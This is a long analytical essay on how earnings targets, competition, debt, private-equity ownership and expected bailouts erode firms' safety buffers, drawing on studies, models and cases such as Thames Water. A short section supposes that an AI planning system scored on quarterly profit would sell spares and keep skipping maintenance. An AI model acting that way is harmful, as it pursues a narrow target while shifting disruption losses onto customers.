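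The high production costs suggest that these firms made more goods than they needed. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of 100 a year and sells 100 units. If it makes 100 units, the cost of each unit includes 1 of fixed cost. If it makes 125, each includes 0.8, so the units it sells account for only 80 of the fixed costs, and the other 20 goes into the value of the unsold stock. Reported profit rises by 20, and the warehouse holds 25 unsold units.

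An earnings target can therefore increase inventory. The extra units are whatever was easiest to make, so they may be of little use in a shortage. A researcher who measured only total inventory would still count them as slack. At other times, firms cut inventory to improve their accounts. Hoberg, Badorf and Lapp (2017) found that American listed companies reduce inventories toward the end of the fiscal year, when the annual balance sheet records them.

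Spare staff time is harder to observe than spare inventory, but injury rates give some indication of it. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared official injury records with analysts' profit forecasts. Injury rates were higher at firms that just met or narrowly beat the forecast than at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. The higher rates were associated with heavier workloads and lower discretionary spending. This is some of the most direct evidence that firms use up a safety margin to reach a target, although it concerns everyday accidents rather than rare disasters.

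### Listed firms, private firms and the wider economy

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) compared American listed firms with private firms of similar size in the same industries. The private firms invested nearly twice as much relative to their assets, and their investment responded more strongly when opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as one would expect if the stock market shortens managers' horizons. But firms choose whether to list their shares, and matching on size and industry cannot remove every difference between the two groups. The data also do not separate investment in spare capacity, such as a backup generator, from investment in expansion, such as a new factory.

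Stephen Terry's *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023) estimated the effect of profit targets on the whole economy. In his data, firms that just met analysts' forecasts had slower growth in research spending, while managers who just missed them received lower pay. He then built a model in which shareholders use profit targets to discipline managers who would otherwise spend too much on projects that benefit themselves. In the model, pressure to meet the targets lowers economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, which adds up to a welfare loss of about 1%.

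The pressure in Terry's model also benefits shareholders. A profit target may likewise benefit them by removing padded budgets along with spare pumps, in which case abolishing the target would bring back some of both. However, Terry's estimates concern research, and nobody has produced a similar figure for reserves.

### The debate over quarterly reports

Changing how often firms report their earnings comes close to testing whether lost slack comes from their objectives, because the same managers would plan for a different reporting period. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required quarterly reports since 1970, after 15 years of requiring only half-yearly ones. In May 2026, it proposed to let companies choose between the two. Supporters of the proposal, such as the bank JPMorgan Chase, say that quarterly reporting encourages short-term thinking, as McGee, Gillison and Sen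 report in *SEC proposes allowing public companies to opt out of quarterly earnings reports*.

The SEC's proposal, *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), reviews the research and calls the evidence on companies' real decisions mixed. Kraft and colleagues (2018) studied American firms between 1950 and 1970 as they moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports, and found that more frequent reporting was associated with a large decline in investment. Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) found that European firms produced more surplus goods and cut more discretionary spending after they had to start reporting quarterly. In Britain, however, making quarterly reports compulsory in 2007 had no significant effect on investment, and a study of Singapore found no sign of short-sighted investment around the threshold at which firms had to report quarterly.

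The British result is weaker than it looks because the rule did not necessarily create a quarterly target. Firms had to describe their position and any major events, but many gave no figures for sales or earnings. In the United States, the SEC exempted some public utilities and transport companies from filing interim reports in both 1955 and 1970 because they already reported to other federal agencies. Studies from that period therefore provide the least evidence about the companies that run infrastructure.

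Ending the quarterly reporting requirement might not end earnings targets either. Larger American companies publish a separate earnings release with about 92% of their quarterly filings, and they could keep doing so. Marcie Frost, who runs the Californian pension fund CalPERS, wants the regulator instead to discourage companies from forecasting their quarterly earnings, according to a letter reprinted in EIN Presswire's *Comment Letter on the Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule*.

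A small experiment by Kamrath and colleagues (2025), described in Klement's *Does the rise of index funds make managers myopic?*, supports her. The researchers asked 47 experienced managers to choose between a strategy with steadier earnings and one with higher long-run returns. Managers were more likely to choose the steadier strategy if told that their firm issued a forecast every quarter than if told it had issued only one in three years. None of their firms' money was at stake, but the researchers varied the target while keeping the decision the same.

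In a survey published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026), 85% of investors considered managers' incentives and pay significantly more important for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting. Investors want frequent information, so they have a reason to blame something other than quarterly reporting. CCMR (2026), a research committee on American capital markets, also opposes the change, arguing that any short-termism probably has several interacting causes that fewer reports may not address. The proposal was still pending in late November 2026, when A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) forecast final rules on the regulator's wider agenda for early 2027.

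### Whether patient investors protect against rare losses

Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubts that American companies are too focused on the short term. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he notes that critics have made this complaint since about 1980. If they were right, decades of neglected investment should have reduced corporate profits by now, but profits were close to record highs. Investors have also been patient enough to pay high prices for young technology and biotechnology companies whose profits, if any, lie many years ahead.

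This is a strong reply to the claim that firms neglect growth. How well it applies to slack depends on the kind of loss. Suppose 500 firms like the one in the example all sell their spares, and disruptions strike them independently. About 25 will suffer a disruption each year, and the firms' combined return will stay near 8.0%, when it could have been 8.6%. A widespread mistake of this kind would probably show up in Kaplan's long record of profits.

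Reported profits would be much less likely to reveal a mistake about disasters that strike many firms at once than about those that strike firms separately. An event with a 2% chance each year has about an even chance of not happening in 35 years. Until it happens, reported profits will be higher in an economy without reserves than in one with them. Even after a disaster, reported profits leave out the losses that fall on customers.

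High valuations for companies with distant profits don't show that investors will also reward spare capacity. A biotechnology company has every reason to tell investors about the drug it hopes to sell. A utility with a spare transformer has no future sales to announce, and outsiders can rarely check whether the transformer works. Even patient investors who would pay for protection may be unable to tell which firms have it.

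### A planning system with the same targets

If a firm gives an AI planning system one of these measures as its objective, the system also plans over that measure's time horizon. Its decisions depend on how the objective is defined. In the example, a planner that maximizes the average return will keep the spare if its model includes the 5% risk, but a planner with the same model that maximizes the chance of reaching 10% will sell it. Better forecasts of disruptions would not change the second planner's choice, because the return with the spare is below 10% whatever the forecast.

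A planner can neglect maintenance even when its objective is an average. Suppose that skipping this year's service saves 0.5 but makes the spare more likely to fail from next year onward. A planner scored only on this year's profit counts the saving but not the later cost, so it skips the service. Next year it is scored only on that year's profit, so it skips the service again.

Human managers have faced these incentives for decades, and some have resisted them. About a fifth of the executives surveyed by Graham and colleagues said they would sacrifice no value for smooth earnings. Like the dispatcher who keeps a reserve that her targets don't require, these executives show a restraint that a planner built around the quarterly target would lack.

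## Whether competition drives out firms that hold slack

A firm that keeps its reserves rather than cutting them to meet a quarterly target still has to compete with firms that cut theirs. If those competitors can charge less, the firm may lose its customers and close, and its reserves would be lost too. Any one firm's choice of objective would then matter little, because firms with reserves would keep going out of business.

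### The selection argument

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists need not assume that firms try to maximize profit, because firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of the drivers planned it.

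Milton Friedman made a similar argument in 1953, in a passage that Blume and Easley (2002) quote in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. He wrote that a business that behaves as if it were maximizing its returns will prosper and expand, while one that does not will lose resources and can survive only with outside help.

Market selection therefore works like an optimizer with realized profit as its objective, and nobody chose that objective. This complicates the explanation that slack is lost because of the objectives firms choose. The owners of a chemical supplier can decide to value its reserves, but if customers then switch to a cheaper rival, the reserves disappear anyway.

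Alchian's standard for survival is less strict than Friedman's. A firm needs only a positive profit, which it can earn by doing better than its actual competitors. If every supplier in an industry holds a reserve, they can all survive while their customers pay for it. Competitive pressure to cut the reserve begins when one supplier stops holding it. Alchian also thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" instead of to careful people who gather facts.

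### Ten quiet years

Suppose two firms sell the same product. In a calm year, the lean firm's costs are 98 and the prudent firm's are 100, because the prudent firm pays 2 for a buffer. Each year there is a 5% chance of a disruption that would cost the lean firm 60. That averages 3 a year, so the buffer is worth its price.

The lean firm now cuts its price, the prudent firm matches it, and each takes in 99 a year. In calm years the lean firm earns 1 and the prudent firm loses 1. If the prudent firm has 10 in cash and cannot borrow, it lasts ten years. The chance of ten years without a disruption is

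$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so the prudent firm will probably close before it ever needs the buffer. At this price the lean firm would lose 2 a year on average over the long run, but ten quiet years of accounts would show only profits.

This can happen only if customers care about small price differences. If they would rather stay with a supplier they know, the prudent firm can charge slightly more and keep its buffer. Credit also has to be scarce. With 40 in cash or loans instead of 10, the prudent firm would last forty years, and the chance of seeing no disruption in that time is only 13%. Finally, buyers must be unable to see which firm has a buffer, since a hospital that could see this might pay that firm 2% more.

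British households choosing an energy supplier could compare prices more easily than they could check how well each supplier was protected against rising wholesale prices. Capponi, Du and Stiglitz (2024), in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?*, attribute the failure of more than 30 British energy companies in 2021 and 2022 to a rapid rise in wholesale gas prices and to poor hedging, meaning the companies had fixed too few of their purchase prices in advance. The missing buffer hurt these companies, but only after they had won their customers.

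A long life is therefore weak evidence that a firm is prudent. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, if 100 lean firms each face an independent 5% risk of a shock each year, about 60 will avoid one for ten years and 8 for fifty. Younger firms might look at those eight old, profitable firms, conclude that buffers are unnecessary, and copy them.

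In Blume and Easley's mathematical model of the selection argument, firms with consistently higher returns do drive out the rest when firms can grow only by reinvesting their own profits. The model has no random disruptions. If they are added, this kind of growth can favor slack, because large losses do lasting damage to a firm's capital. Suppose a lean firm's capital grows by 6.5% in a calm year and shrinks by 40% in a disruption. Its average return is 4.2%, slightly more than a prudent firm's steady 4%, and after ten quiet years it is 27% larger than the prudent firm. Over many decades, however, its capital grows by only about 3.5% a year, so the prudent firm, if still in business, overtakes it.

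Outside investment makes selection less reliable. Blume and Easley show that when investors disagree about which firms are profitable, those with mistaken beliefs can keep a firm that does not maximize profit in business, and their wealth may grow. Such investors could rescue a prudent firm because they overvalue safety, or fund a reckless one because they ignore the risk.

### What a shortage pays

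Competition can also reward slack. A firm that can still deliver in a shortage can charge more and take customers from rivals, while one that cannot may lose its place in the market. Toyota outsold General Motors in the United States in 2021, when chips ran short. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, describe a fire at a Philips semiconductor plant in March 2000 that cut off parts for the phone maker Ericsson. Ericsson lost sales estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars and later left the mobile phone business.

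The rarer the shortage, the larger the reward must be. Imagine a distributor that normally sells pumps for 100 and pays 10 a year to keep a spare one in stock. If a shortage has a 5% chance each year, the distributor must charge an extra 200 for the spare during a shortage, or 300 in total. If a shortage comes every 3.7 years, a price of 137 is enough.

The second figure is realistic for many disruptions. *Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) cites McKinsey Global Institute interviews in which experts said a company has a disruption lasting one to two months every 3.7 years on average. If these disruptions occur at random, a lean firm has only about a 7% chance of avoiding them for ten years, so the argument about quiet years applies mainly to much rarer events.

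If an anti-gouging law limits price rises in an emergency to 10%, the distributor can earn at most an extra 10 on the spare pump. With a 5% yearly risk of an emergency, that averages 0.5 a year, while storing the pump still costs 10 a year. Price caps like the one in the Texas electricity market can weaken the reward for spare capacity in the same way. Such rules protect people who could not pay 300 for a pump and make it less profitable for a dominant seller to create a shortage by holding goods back. But the distributor then needs another reason to keep the spare, such as the hope that grateful customers will return.

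Shared suppliers also weaken the reward for holding slack. A firm that pays to maintain contracts with two suppliers gains nothing in a shortage if both buy from the same factory and it burns down. If the firm instead pays one supplier to keep spare capacity, a rival may be able to buy the extra output in an emergency unless the contract gives priority to the firm that paid for it.

### Whether more competition means less slack

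Elliott and colleagues model firms that need several custom-made inputs and have several possible suppliers of each. A supply relationship works with probability *x*, its strength, which a firm can raise by spending money on it, for example by visiting the supplier's factory to prevent misunderstandings. If a firm needs *m* inputs, has *n* possible suppliers of each, and a share *r* of those suppliers can produce, the firm itself can produce with probability

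$$\left[1-(1-xr)^n\right]^m$$

Its suppliers depend on their own suppliers, so the formula applies again at every stage of the chain. With two inputs and two possible suppliers of each, it gives these results:

| Strength of each relationship | Firms able to produce after 10 stages | Firms able to produce in an extremely long chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 87% | 86% |
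| 0.80 | 42% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% |

Weakening all relationships from 0.95 to 0.90 does little harm, but weakening them from 0.85 to 0.80 stops more than half of the remaining production even in the shorter chain. In the extremely long chain, production collapses suddenly at a strength of about 0.84. A slight tightening of credit or a growing backlog in the commercial courts could push relationships below that point.

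In a model where firms choose how much to spend on their relationships, a range of supply networks ends up at the edge of collapse. A planner maximizing total welfare would never put a network there. The firms know the risks to their relationships and choose the most profitable response, but each ignores how its own reliability benefits firms further down the chain. Many networks would stay at the edge even if firms expected a shock. This supports the view that lost slack comes from firms' objectives, since the planner uses the same technology and differs from the firms only in what it maximizes.

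In this model, competition makes the loss of slack worse. High profits attract new firms, which push profits down and give firms less reason to pay for strong relationships. Entry can continue until the network is on the edge of breakdown, where falling reliability discourages more firms from entering.

Capponi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about competition. Their suppliers must install capacity before they know how much customers will want. Extra capacity lowers a supplier's later costs, but part of the saving goes to customers through lower prices. If suppliers build too little, they can protect their profit margins by charging more. The rule by which they choose capacity *K* differs from the planner's by one term:

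$$E\left[\frac{\partial p}{\partial K}\,Y_{\text{spot}}\right] < 0$$

Here *p* is the price on the spot market, where customers buy at short notice, and $Y_{\text{spot}}$ is the amount they buy there. The term is negative because extra capacity lowers the price, so suppliers build less than the planner would, even without rare disasters. The gap narrows with more competitors, because each supplier then has less power to raise prices.

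The main version of this model assumes customers can always get the goods at some price, so the missing capacity raises prices but does not cause outages. In an extension with rare, large shocks, suppliers cannot serve everyone and concentrate on nearby customers at higher margins.

The two models give different results about competition because they describe different ways of making money from reliability. Elliott and colleagues' model fits a parts maker that earns nothing when it fails to deliver, since competition reduces the profit that would pay for its backup. A power company that earns more from its working generators when electricity is scarce is closer to Capponi and colleagues' model, and a new competitor would reduce that gain.

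Grossman and colleagues show that firms can even buy too much resilience. For example, a bakery with a backup oven can still sell 100 loaves when its main oven fails, but its customers would have bought 80 of them next door. The bakery counts the profit on all 100, although the profit on those 80 is mostly taken from its neighbor. However, customers also gain more from having the bakery open than they pay for its bread, and this second effect pushes firms toward buying too little resilience.

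In the model, firms choose suppliers at home, abroad, or both. With a standard form of demand, the two effects cancel out, and a subsidy for backup suppliers is useful only because firms charge more than their costs. If customers become more sensitive to price as prices rise, as they do for many consumer goods, the profit taken from rivals can be the larger effect, and the government may do better to discourage backups. This result applies much better to competing dishwasher brands than to a city's only water supplier, which has no rivals to take customers from.

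All three models assume that firms know the odds of a bad year and have enough cash to last until one comes. The models explain why well-informed firms might choose the wrong amount of slack, but they leave out the prudent firm that runs out of cash during a long stretch without a bad year.

### Evidence from share prices and the pandemic

Hendricks, Singhal and Zhang (2009), in *The effect of operational slack, diversification, and vertical relatedness*, studied 307 supply chain disruptions that listed firms announced between 1987 and 1998. Investors reacted less negatively when a firm had more slack in its supply chain. Having a wider range of businesses made no significant difference to their reaction.

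Hendricks and Singhal (2009), in *Demand-Supply Mismatches and Stock Market Reaction*, examined 276 announcements of excess inventory between 1990 and 2002 and found that share prices fell significantly. Such an announcement also reveals that the firm misjudged demand, so the fall is not simply a penalty for holding stock.

The study of disruptions covers only firms that had one, so it cannot show whether slack paid for itself over the years without a disruption. A smaller fall in the share price also does not show that a firm was more likely to survive.

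Studies of the pandemic bear more directly on the selection argument. *Exploring the role of organizational slack in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) followed listed American manufacturers over 12 quarters and found that slack reduced the pandemic's harm to their performance. *Firm Resources, Strategies, and Survival and Growth During COVID-19* used World Bank surveys to study survival as well as sales growth, and found that larger firms, subsidiaries and firms with foreign or state owners did better. Many of these firms could get money from a parent company or a government, which is the outside help that Friedman treated as an exception. They may therefore have survived more because of their owners' support than because of their own buffers.

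Research that begins with the firms in business just before the pandemic also cannot show what happened during the calm years before it. If cheaper rivals had already driven out the firms with the largest buffers by 2019, those firms would be missing from the data. A direct test would have to follow the market shares of firms with large and small buffers from the start of a long calm period through the next disruption.

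### Whether AI would speed up selection

AI could shorten the time a prudent firm can survive while waiting for a disruption, though this is a conjecture. Suppose a better planner lets the lean firm in the earlier example cut its price further, so that the prudent firm loses 2 a year instead of 1. Its cash then lasts five years instead of ten, and the chance that no disruption comes in time to save it rises from 60% to 77%. Shopping programs that always find the cheapest seller would add to the pressure by making customers more sensitive to price. Kulveit and colleagues use similar reasoning about competition to forecast that firms with strict human oversight will fall behind.

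The retailers' trials of AI ordering do not test whether competition drives out firms that hold slack, because they did not follow the retailers' rivals. Alibaba's saving in capital costs would also be too small by itself to drive a large competitor out of business.

AI might instead help prudent firms survive. Amazon's planner ordered more stock once its simulation included failed deliveries. A bank with a similarly realistic model of a supplier's risks could see why the supplier was losing money in calm years and lend it enough to keep going. A hospital could use such a model to compare suppliers before signing a contract, if the suppliers were willing to show the hospital how much stock they hold.

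## Debt, private-equity ownership and expected bailouts

A bank loan may help a prudent supplier keep its buffer through the calm years. But the owners of a firm that already owes a lot have less reason to hold a buffer, because they can lose only what they have invested. If a disaster costs more than that, the lenders bear the rest, and sometimes a government covers part of it.

### How debt changes the value of a buffer

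Suppose a firm has assets worth 100 and a 5% chance of a disaster that would destroy 40 of that value. A buffer costing 1 would prevent the loss. If the firm has no debt, its owners expect to lose 2 without the buffer, so it is worth buying. If the firm owes 90, the owners' stake is only 10, and the disaster would wipe out that stake and cost the lenders the other 30. The owners then expect to lose only 0.5 without the buffer, so they decline to spend 1 on it.

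| Average value | With the buffer | Without the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' stake, no debt | 99 | 98 |
| Owners' stake, debt of 90 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Lenders' claim, debt of 90 | 90 | 88.5 |

The disaster, the buffer and the planner are the same in both cases, and debt changes only whose losses the owners count. A moderate debt would not have this effect. Once the debt *D* is above 60, the lenders share in the loss, but the owners still prefer the buffer as long as

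$$99 - D > 0.95\,(100 - D) \quad\Rightarrow\quad D < 80$$

Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) that owners of an indebted firm gain from risk because they keep the profit if a gamble succeeds and share the loss with lenders if it fails. Stewart Myers added in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977) that such owners also turn down worthwhile investments when much of the benefit would go to lenders. In the example, the buffer is worth 2 on average, and lenders get 1.5 of that.

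If lenders expect the owners to drop the buffer, they will lend only 88.5 in return for a promise to repay 90, and the owners will end up with 98 in total. The owners would end up with 99 if lenders believed their promise to keep the buffer, so they have a reason to accept loan terms that require one. Such terms work only if the lender can check that the buffer exists, and a lender who expects a government rescue has little reason to insist on them.

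Jensen later argued nearly the opposite in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986). He claimed that managers with spare cash tend to waste it on unprofitable expansion, and that debt stops them because they have to pay the cash out as interest. On this view, debt removes slack and leaves the firm better run.

Most tests of these theories use leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a firm mostly with borrowed money that the firm itself must repay. A buyout is an imperfect test because it can change both the firm's objective and how hard the firm pursues it. Debt reduces the share of losses that owners take into account, and the new owners may also supervise managers more closely.

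### Supermarket shelves after a buyout

In *Running on Empty* (2011), the economist David Matsa studied how debt affects whether supermarkets keep products in stock. US government surveyors visit stores every month to record the prices of particular products, and their records also show which products have run out. An earlier version of the study, in his doctoral thesis *The Impact of Financial Incentives on Firm Behavior* (2006), describes records covering almost 220,000 products at 9,500 stores from 1988 to 2005, when 34 supermarket firms went through buyouts.

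Matsa compared the same stores before and after a buyout, allowing for national trends. In the thesis, the share of products out of stock rose by 0.4 percentage points, or about 9%. The rise began within a year and lasted ten years or more on average. The stores had shown no unusual trend in the two years before the buyout was announced. The out-of-stock rate changed little for products that distributors deliver and help restock, which suggests that the supermarkets' own stock management had got worse.

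More empty shelves could still fit Jensen's theory, because some managers overstock to avoid customer complaints, and debt might force them to stop. Matsa wrote in the thesis that it was difficult to tell which mechanism was at work, but in the 2011 article favored the explanation that indebted firms cut stock to save cash for debt payments.

Matsa's estimates for Safeway suggest that such cuts can hurt the firm itself. Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5* (2011) reports that Safeway borrowed heavily in 1986 and cut its inventory by $75 million within two years. This saved $19 million a year, but Matsa estimates that it reduced long-run profits by about $68 million. Customers who cannot find what they want may start shopping elsewhere. The net effect on Safeway depends on the period the $68 million covers. If it is a single total, four years of savings would outweigh it.

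Direct evidence for Jensen's argument that debt disciplines managers is mixed. Cohn, Mills and Towery (2013) used the tax returns of firms in 317 American buyouts between 1995 and 2007, and found little evidence that operations improved. Firms that published their accounts did improve, which may explain why earlier studies based on such accounts were more favorable. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, studied five companies that took on heavy debt in the 1980s, four of them through buyouts. The companies sold assets, laid off staff and restricted spending to repay the debt. Safeway and the oil company Phillips were profitable when the GAO reported, but the other three had gone bankrupt.

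### Nursing homes and hospitals

Residents cannot easily leave a nursing home that has too few staff, whereas a supermarket with empty shelves loses customers. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines American nursing homes after private-equity funds bought them. These funds raise money from investors, buy firms largely with debt and usually resell them within a few years. The study follows 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. Between 2000 and 2017, funds bought 1,674 of the roughly 12,400 homes in the data.

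In a simple before-and-after comparison, deaths during the stay or the next 90 days rose by about 2% after the purchases. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients, which could hide a decline in care. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared similar patients who lived at different distances from a fund-owned home. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, so distance affects where they go but has little to do with their health. With this method, they found that going to a fund-owned home raised the death rate by 11%.

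The estimated increase in mortality depends on the data and method. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, put it at 10%, which implied 20,150 deaths over twelve years. The July 2021 draft by Gupta and colleagues put it at 13% and the deaths at 28,000. The studies cannot fully correct for how funds choose which nursing homes to buy. The effects also varied between patients, and some benefited slightly.

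Private-equity funds that bought nursing homes cut the homes' cash reserves and some of their staffing. According to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021), cash on hand fell by 38% and interest payments more than tripled. Many funds also sold the buildings and leased them back, and lease payments rose by 75%. Nursing assistants and practical nurses, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours, but registered nurses worked 8% more.

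The researchers attribute the extra registered nurses to regulators' greater focus on them, including in how Medicare sets payments. If they are right, the same owners cut one kind of staff and added another according to what the payer rewarded, which supports the explanation based on firms' objectives. Gupta and colleagues also expect that the funds' homes would treat patients better if payments depended more on patients' outcomes. They found that quality declined mainly at homes with higher financial liabilities, which suggests that debt mattered as well as the change of owner.

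The pandemic tested the homes' buffers, with conflicting results. Braun, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Performance of Private Equity–Owned US Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared 543 homes owned by such funds with almost 11,000 others:

| Share of homes, before adjustment | Owned by private equity | Other for-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week's supply of N95 masks | 77% | 86% | 89% |
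| A week's supply of gowns | 64% | 88% | 91% |
| Short of nursing staff | 11% | 16% | 14% |

After adjustment for differences between the homes, those owned by private equity were still more likely to be short of masks and gowns, but the gaps in staffing disappeared. Death rates from COVID-19 did not differ significantly. A study by Ashvin Gandhi and two colleagues, described in Tradeoffs' *Have Private Equity Nursing Homes Done Worse With COVID-19* (2020), found that homes owned by private-equity funds were less likely to run short of protective equipment or to have an outbreak. The two studies used federal data from the same crisis but reached opposite findings on equipment, so it is hard to conclude that private-equity owners in general had thinner buffers against it.

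Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) used Medicare records from 2009 to 2019 to compare 51 hospitals bought by private-equity funds with 259 similar hospitals. The purchases were associated with a 25.4% increase in conditions that patients acquired in hospital, mainly falls and infections from tubes in large veins. HealthDay (2023) reports that infections after surgery doubled at the purchased hospitals, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 stays, although those hospitals performed fewer operations. In-hospital deaths fell slightly compared with the other hospitals, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge.

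Staff cuts are a plausible cause of the falls, because nurses who have time to check on patients can prevent many of them. But Kannan and colleagues inferred this from staff cuts at other hospitals and clinics that private-equity funds had bought, according to Medical Economics' *What happens to patient care after private equity acquires a hospital*.

### Where private-equity owners did no harm or did better

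Other parts of health care show little sign of harm. In *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after funds bought family doctors' practices, and a modest fall in emergency visits. Gandhi and colleagues also found that funds' purchases increased nurse availability in more competitive nursing home markets and reduced it in less competitive ones. A fund has more reason to pay for staff when it needs to attract patients.

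Sabrina Howell, one of the researchers in the nursing home study, and three colleagues studied infrastructure directly in *All Clear for Takeoff* (2022), which compares airports around the world. After private-equity funds took over, airports attracted more passengers, airlines and routes, and had fewer cancelled flights. Other private owners brought little improvement, so the gain did not come simply from privatization. An airport earns more when it can handle more flights reliably, which gives its owners a reason to invest in capacity and reliability. Fewer cancellations are evidence of better everyday reliability, but more passengers may leave less room to recover when a storm closes a runway.

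Private-equity ownership can also provide a financial buffer. In *Private Equity and Financial Fragility during the Crisis* (2019), Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Filippo Mezzanotti studied British companies during the 2008 financial crisis. Companies owned by private-equity funds cut investment less than similar companies did and gained market share. The funds put in more money and helped them borrow, and the effect was stronger where the fund had more resources when the crisis began. The companies' own cash and debt figures would not have shown this reserve.

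However, a fund has no duty to use its reserve. Its own liability is limited too, so it can put money into companies worth saving and abandon the rest.

### Thames Water

Thames Water, Britain's largest water company, has about 16 million customers. A group led by the Australian investment firm Macquarie owned it from 2006 to 2017, while the company's debt roughly tripled to more than £10 billion. Pension funds and other investors later held most of the shares. In March 2024, the shareholders refused to invest a planned £500 million, and the largest of them soon wrote off its whole stake.

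Thames Water now owes about £20 billion. LBC's *Thames Water unveils proposals to push back debts due* reports that lenders recently agreed to provide another £2.4 billion, on top of a £3 billion emergency loan, to keep it running until autumn 2027. The company also wants to postpone more than £12 billion of repayments from March 2027 to March 2028. The court hearing on the extension is on 13 January 2027, according to *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn* (Wraight, 2026).

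In December 2026, more than 100 of Thames Water's creditors submitted what they called their final rescue plan, according to LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing*. They would invest £3.5 billion, lend more than £6.5 billion and write off £6.4 billion, or 40% of the debt that Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026) identifies as Class A. They would take no dividends during a turnaround of almost ten years. Thames's board supports the plan, and the regulator, Ofwat, is reviewing it. If it fails, the company may enter special administration, in which a court-appointed administrator keeps the water running while looking for a new owner or financial structure.

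The plan also shows how debt can weaken a regulator. The creditors would set aside £1.47 billion to fix problems at the company, and in return they want some penalties for poor performance waived for a time. Fines are meant to make owners take their customers' losses into account. But when a company is close to bankruptcy, its owners have little to lose, and a large fine may take money that would otherwise pay for repairs.

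Thames Water is a single case, and debt was not the only pressure on it. Ofwat limits what the company can charge, and years of low bills left less money for pipes and treatment works. A company with less debt might have neglected them too, but it would have had more room to borrow when its difficulties began.

### Why firms may copy each other's risks

A firm that expects to be rescued may have less reason to hold a buffer, even if it has no debt. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole explain why moral hazard can spread from firm to firm.

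Their model concerns banks that fund long-term investments with short-term loans and may run out of cash in a crisis. A central bank can help them by cutting interest rates, but this affects every borrower and distorts the whole economy. The cut is worth the distortion if many banks are in trouble, but not if only one is. Each bank is therefore safer taking a risk that many others also take.

The earlier example can show how this works with buffers. Suppose 100 firms without debt face a disaster that would strike them all at once. A rescue would refund 30 of the 40 that each unprotected firm loses. Rescuing a firm is worth 20 to the public, but the program does 600 of damage in total to the rest of the economy, so the government acts only if more than 30 firms need help.

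| Other firms without a buffer | Government response | Expected loss without a buffer | Cost of a buffer | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No rescue | 2.0 | 1 | Keep the buffer |
| 60 | Rescue | 0.5 | 1 | Drop the buffer |

A firm has good reason to keep its buffer when almost every other firm has one, but gains by dropping it when most others have dropped theirs. When no firm has a buffer, disasters destroy an average of 200 in assets a year, which buffers costing 100 would have saved. The same 100 firms, with equally good planners, can end up with buffers or without them.

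A rescue also reduces what a firm with a buffer can gain in a crisis, because it keeps rivals in business that would otherwise have failed.

The argument depends on firms expecting a rescue and facing the same disaster. Firms can also share a weakness for reasons unrelated to rescues, such as relying on similar AI planners, so finding many unprotected firms in a crisis doesn't show that they expected a rescue.

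### Airline buybacks and the aid of 2020

US airlines are a popular example of this kind of moral hazard. Bloomberg calculated in March 2020 that the largest carriers had spent 96% of their free cash flow over the previous decade on share buybacks. American Airlines alone had spent more than $12 billion. Travel then almost stopped, and Congress provided passenger airlines with $25 billion to pay their staff and offered another $25 billion in loans. Two more rounds raised the payroll aid to $54 billion.

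Airlines that bought back shares chose to pay out cash they could have kept. American Airlines lost $8.9 billion in 2020, less than it had spent buying back its own shares. But the buybacks don't show that airlines expected a bailout, and the evidence for that motive is mixed.

Congress gave airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees after the September 2001 attacks, so investors could imagine another rescue. But United, Delta and Northwest all went bankrupt in the following years, and their shareholders got nothing. An owner who remembered those bankruptcies would not have assumed that the government would protect her shares.

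Optimism may explain airlines' low cash reserves better than the expectation of a bailout does. In 2017, American Airlines' chief executive told investors that he did not think the company would ever lose money again. If he believed it, he had no reason to keep cash for a severe downturn, whether or not he expected a rescue. Buybacks were also common at large U.S. companies with no history of federal aid, partly because buybacks raise earnings per share.

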